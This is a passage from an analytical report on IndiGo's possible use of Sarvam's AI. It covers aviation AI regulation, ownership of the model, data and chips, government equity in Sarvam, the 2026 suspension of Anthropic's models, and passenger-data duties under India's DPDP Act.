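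The regulator, the DGCA, also gave IndiGo a financial reason to upgrade its software. It required a ₹50 crore bank guarantee and will release ₹15 crore of it only after accepting improvements to the airline's digital systems. The nine-month deadline passed in October 2026. Neither the regulator nor the airline appears to have announced whether IndiGo met it, or whether Sarvam was involved in the work. In December 2025, IndiGo commissioned an outside review from Chief Aviation Advisors, an American firm, but that does not appear to be public either.

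### Safety rules on AI

Aviation regulators have only begun to write rules for AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI systems into three levels in its 2024 guidance. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems work alongside a person who supervises them, and level 3 systems act with more independence. Developers have to provide more evidence of safety for systems that have more authority and could cause more harm. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation.

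Under EASA's guidance, an assistant that finds a passage in a manual would probably be at level 1, and one that changes rosters under a controller's supervision would probably be at level 2. The guidance does not govern IndiGo's domestic flights, but it is a useful model for deciding how much testing each tool needs.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use. The second kind is harder to show to be safe, because a test result may no longer apply after the system changes. Updates to a fixed model, such as Sarvam's in November 2026, cause a similar problem, because an airline using the model for safety-related work would have to repeat its tests.

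India's DGCA does not appear to have issued comparable rules for AI, but its existing rules make airlines and their managers responsible for operational decisions. One of the six violations in the December case was improper delegation of operational control. If IndiGo let an AI agent extend a crew's duty or cancel flights without an authorized person's approval, it could face the same charge.

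## Who controls the model, the data and the chips

An airline is answerable for what its AI systems do, so it needs to know who else could change them, read the data in them or switch them off. Sarvam markets its AI as sovereign. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026), Shreya Joshi reports that analysts increasingly treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, because a country may control its models but not its chips.

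In February 2026, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan argued for a stricter standard, AI built from scratch without external dependencies, according to *India Must Build Sovereign AI or Risk Becoming a 'Digital Colony'* (2026). Sarvam does not meet that standard because it trains and runs its models on American chips.

The table compares Sarvam's service with two alternatives open to IndiGo.

| | Sarvam's service | Foreign model hosted in India | Open-weight model on IndiGo's servers |
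|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the supplier | Indian founders and investors, with foreign minority shareholders | Usually an American company | IndiGo needs no supplier to keep its copy running |
| Who trained the model | Sarvam, in India | The foreign developer | A foreign developer, or Sarvam |
| Where it runs | Data centres in India, or the customer's own | Data centres in India under a foreign operator | IndiGo's premises |
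| Who holds passenger data | Sarvam, or IndiGo if it runs the system itself | The cloud company, under contract | IndiGo |
| Who makes the chips | Nvidia | Nvidia or another American company | Nvidia or another foreign company |

### Who owns Sarvam

Raghavan, his co-founder Pratyush Kumar and HCLTech, all Indian, together own about 48% of Sarvam. Foreign shareholders include Bessemer, Khosla Ventures and Nvidia, but no foreign investor is known to have control. The founders could still sell to a foreign company. IndiGo's stake is too small to block a sale, so IndiGo would need a contract that let it leave, or keep running the software itself, if Sarvam were sold.

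Sarvam could hardly have avoided foreign money. ThePrint's *Modi’s high-stakes push for sovereign AI faces reality check* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes Indian venture capital firms as wary of the large, risky bets that AI requires. Among foreign investors, SoftBank, Prosus, Andreessen Horowitz and General Atlantic turned Sarvam down, and Accel withdrew late in the talks because of doubts about Sarvam's late start and business model.

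### The state's support

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years, according to Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*. Sarvam is one of 12 organisations the Mission chose to develop foundation models. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau put the financial and computing support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore.

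Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* gives a much smaller subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, for the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips over six months. This is almost exactly 40% of the larger figure, ₹246.72 crore, and the Mission usually subsidises 40% of the cost of computing. The two figures therefore probably describe the same chips, with ₹246.72 crore as the full price. Six months on 4,096 chips is about 17.9 million chip-hours, so the price would be about ₹138 per chip per hour.

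Accounts of the government's share of the computing bill also differ. Inc42 cites sources who told Moneycontrol that developers of foundation models would get a 100% subsidy, while a government explainer from PIB mentions support for up to 25% of computing costs. The government may have covered Sarvam's whole bill, 40% of it as the usual subsidy and the remaining ₹148 crore in return for a claim on shares. Kumar called the arrangement "compute-for-equity" in reply to critics such as the software entrepreneur Paras Chopra, who had asked why Sarvam kept taxpayer-subsidised work closed. Sarvam promised to release the models and later did.

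### How the government could become a shareholder

In return for the computing power, Sarvam issued compulsorily convertible debentures to the government, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, which cites The Economic Times. A debenture is a loan to a company. The company repays an ordinary debenture in cash, but a compulsorily convertible one must turn into shares on a date or after an event set out in its terms. Sarvam therefore never has to repay the loan in cash, and the two sides can leave the company's valuation to a later funding round.

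Sarvam has not published the conversion terms. If the full ₹246.72 crore converted at August's price of ₹344,570 a share, the government would receive about 7,160 shares, or 1.7% of the company. If only the ₹148 crore converted, it would receive about 4,300 shares, or 1.0%. Both results fit the 1–2% stake that The Economic Times reported. Holders of such debentures often get a discount on the share price, which would make the government's stake larger. Issuing 7,160 shares would reduce IndiGo's holding only slightly, from 0.3% to about 0.295%.

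In June, the government was expected to convert to equity during the funding round. Sarvam completed the round in August, but neither side appears to have announced a conversion. Press reports of the August share issue do not list the government as an investor, though a conversion could be a separate transaction. The government's stake is therefore best treated as planned.

The ministry in charge had earlier considered taking 2–4% of each start-up that received chips, according to *MeitY may seek equity in exchange for subsidised GPU access*. Some investors worried about conflicts of interest. The government buys from Sarvam and writes the rules for its industry, so as a shareholder it would have a reason to favour Sarvam over competitors. A stake of 1–2% gives the government very few votes, and no special rights have been reported. Its power over Sarvam comes mainly from its contracts and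 its control of subsidised chips.

### Where the model runs

Sarvam can install its systems on a customer's premises. According to the Press Information Bureau, Sarvam's system for UIDAI, the agency that runs India's Aadhaar identity numbers, will operate inside the agency's own secure infrastructure. IndiGo could ask for the same arrangement, which would keep recordings and bookings on the airline's machines.

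An airline could also use Sarvam's cloud. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that Sarvam is presenting its Token Factory service as an Indian alternative, with models running on chips in India. The service also offers foreign models, so an airline can have Indian hosting and an Indian operator without using an Indian model.

Many American cloud companies also have data centres in India, and Indian aviation already relies on them. DigiYatra, the facial-recognition system that passengers use at airports, runs on Amazon's cloud. The Wire's *The Chimera Called AI Hub* objects that "hosting is not the same as owning", and two recent cases support the point.

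In 2025 Microsoft blocked Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with Russian backing, from accessing its own data on Microsoft's cloud, citing sanctions. The standoff lasted a week. Abhishek Singh, the first chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, told Bloomberg the episode was "a reality check".

In the second case, the American developer Anthropic said on 12 June 2026 that it would disable its two most advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. The US government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals on national security grounds, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. The government lifted the restrictions after the company added safeguards, according to The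 American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (1 July 2026).

An airline whose voice agent used one of those models would have needed a replacement that day. A data centre in Mumbai would not have helped, because the order concerned who could use the models and Anthropic switched them off everywhere. But the interruption lasted less than three weeks and affected only the most advanced models, which an airline has little need for when answering questions about baggage.

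An open-weight model on IndiGo's own servers gives the best protection against this kind of interruption, since the developer cannot switch off a copy that the airline has already downloaded. IMA India recommends that Indian companies take a strong open model, train it further on their own data and in Indian languages, and run it on computers in India. Sarvam 105B is one candidate, and its permissive licence would let IndiGo keep using the model even if Sarvam failed or a foreign company bought it.

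The disadvantage of running the system itself is that IndiGo would have to buy and maintain servers, keep spare capacity for days of fog, and employ engineers to run the system at night. It would also need speech models. Sarvam sells Saaras and Bulbul as services and does not appear to offer the current versions for download, so an airline that wanted to run everything itself might have to use a competitor's speech recognition.

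### Dependence on Nvidia

An airline would still depend on foreign chips under any of these options. The IndiaAI Mission had 38,000 AI chips in early 2026, and American firms supplied all of them, according to Joshi. A team at IIT Madras is working on an Indian processor, but Bloomberg reports that it is not expected before 2028. It would use a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations older than the one used for Nvidia's current chips.

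Chips and hosted models carry different risks. If the US government stopped chip exports to India, the chips already in Indian data centres would keep working, and passengers calling IndiGo would notice nothing at first. A shortage would develop over months or years, as chips failed and demand grew. Sarvam would be affected sooner than IndiGo, because training a trillion-parameter model takes far more computing than answering an airline's calls.

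India had fewer than 80,000 high-end AI chips in mid-2026, and the United States had about a hundred times as many, according to Bloomberg. But in October Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* found that India's computing capacity was severely underused at home, despite subsidized prices. Both can be true because a company training a large model needs thousands of connected chips for months, and few Indian companies have the money or the need for that.

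Sarvam plans to build more capacity with state governments, including a 50-megawatt site in Odisha and a 20-megawatt one in Tamil Nadu. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the Odisha site could run about 25,000. The chips would be under Indian control in everyday use, but Sarvam would almost certainly have to buy them from Nvidia or another American company.

### The agreement with IBM

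IBM and Sarvam agreed in July 2026 to serve governments and regulated companies. IBM contributes Sovereign Core, software that lets a customer control its own data and operations and set the rules for how its AI runs. Sarvam supplies the language and voice models that run on it. The intended uses include handling complaints and processing documents, which airlines also have to do.

Customers will be able to try the combination at an IBM centre in Lucknow. The companies described pilots and demonstrations but named no customers, prices or results. IndiGo is not part of the agreement, but it could be a natural buyer because it is a regulated company that receives complaints in many languages.

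Because IBM is American, the partnership also narrows what Sarvam can mean by "sovereign". Sriram Raghavan, who runs IBM's software business in India, said that sovereign AI "is not simply about where AI runs" and that customers need control over how they govern and operate it. By this definition, a bank in Mumbai could have a sovereign system built largely from American parts. If the US government barred IBM from serving a customer, software already installed might keep working but could stop receiving security updates.

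### Passenger data

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 places most of the legal duties on the data fiduciary, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a passenger's call, that is IndiGo. A supplier that handles the data on IndiGo's behalf, such as Sarvam, is a data processor. IndiGo may use a processor only under a valid contract and remains responsible for what the processor does with the data.

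The Act is coming into force in stages. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and Notification of the DPDP Rules* gives the dates:

- On 14 November 2025, the provisions setting up the Data Protection Board, which enforces the law, took effect.
- On 14 November 2026, the rules for consent managers took effect. These are registered services through which people can give and withdraw consent.
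- On 14 May 2027, the main duties of businesses begin.

Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* gives the last date as 13 May. The one-day difference is probably because the rules are dated 13 November 2025 but were published a day later. IAPP's *Dawn of India's new privacy era* reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said in 2025 that he wanted to shorten the transition. In September 2026, however, lawyers were still working to the May deadline. Until that deadline, an older provision of the Information Technology Act requires companies to take reasonable care of sensitive data such as payment details.

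When the passenger phones about her cancelled flight to Patna, the recording contains her voice, and the booking has her phone number and her father's name. IndiGo can probably use this information to rebook her without separate consent, because the Act allows a company to use data that a person has volunteered for a particular purpose. Where the airline does rely on consent, it must first explain in plain language what data it wants and why, and offer that explanation in English and all 22 scheduled languages.

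Training Sarvam's next speech model on her recording is a different purpose, for which IndiGo would generally need her specific consent. If Sarvam itself decided to use the recording this way, it would probably become a data fiduciary too, with its own duties to her. IndiGo must erase her data, and make Sarvam do the same, once neither the original purpose nor another law requires keeping it. But it is hard to remove one caller's voice from a model already trained on it, so the contract should forbid training on recordings unless the passenger has agreed.

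IndiGo cannot delete every recording after the call, because the 2025 rules require companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year and protect them with measures such as encryption and access controls. If the data leaks, IndiGo must tell the affected passengers and the Board without delay. It must also give the Board a detailed report within 72 hours, so Sarvam would have to notify IndiGo much sooner.

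Bookings for children need special care because the Act requires a parent's verifiable consent for most uses of data about anyone under 18. A 2026 government order clarified the consent rules for children and people with disabilities, along with the requirements for data audits, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

The maximum penalty for inadequate security is ₹250 crore, more than eleven times what the aviation regulator fined IndiGo for the December 2025 cancellations. IndiGo could try to recover such a penalty from Sarvam under their contract, but the maximum is over five times Sarvam's revenue in the year to March 2026.

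The Act does not require IndiGo to choose an Indian supplier. Companies may send personal data abroad unless the government restricts the country or the type of data. The government can also designate large holders of data as "significant" and require them to keep specified categories in India (Stocktwits, *Government notifies DPDP rules, sets 18-month roadmap for data protection regime*). IndiGo is a plausible candidate because of its size, though the government does not appear to have designated it. Even if it did, a foreign supplier with data centres in India could probably comply. Sarvam's legal advantage is therefore small unless the government writes stricter rules.

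### The "digital colony" argument

Raghavan made the case for Indian models at the Bengaluru Tech Summit on 17 November 2026. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence", he said, and compared this with colonial India, which exported cotton and imported cloth. According to Business Standard, he argued that foreign developers use Indians' questions to improve their models, which attracts more Indian users, who supply still more data.

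The comparison applies better to consumer chatbots than to an airline. Large AI companies generally promise business customers not to train on their data by default, and IndiGo could put that promise in a contract. It would need the same promise from Sarvam, which has at least as much reason to want recordings of Indian callers.

The risk of losing access is harder to deal with by contract, since a supplier has to obey its own government. After the June order, the brokerage Bernstein warned that Indian companies relying on foreign models could fall "one or two generations" behind American and Chinese competitors, according to *India Urged to Build Indigenous AI Models to Avoid Dependence* (2026). Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) treats the order as support for Raghavan's warnings.

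Critics reply that Indian models are behind too. Sarvam compares its main model with its foreign competitors' small, cheap models, so an airline that used only Sarvam would already face the gap that Bernstein fears for the future. Rhodium Group argues that India's efforts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls" and that Chinese open models are an attractive starting point. Building on those models would replace one foreign dependence with a milder one, since a downloaded model keeps working.

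Sarvam has found it hard to satisfy its critics. When it released its Mistral-based model in 2025, the Silicon Valley investor Deedy Das called it "embarrassing", partly because it had only 23 downloads in two days. After Sarvam switched to training from scratch, critics began criticizing its chips and investors instead.

Joshi concludes that most countries cannot achieve full sovereignty and should spread their dependence among partners while building strength where they can. Ian Bremmer of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Bloomberg that India "can't and won't out-OpenAI OpenAI" and should aim to control things that will become scarce as AI gets cheaper, such as energy and privileged data.

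IndiGo could apply the same reasoning on a smaller scale by using whichever model resolves the most calls and keeping a copy of Sarvam 105B on its own servers in case a supplier cuts off access. The reserve model would have to work with the same booking tools, and IndiGo would need to test it occasionally on live calls to catch problems such as misheard city names before having to rely on it.
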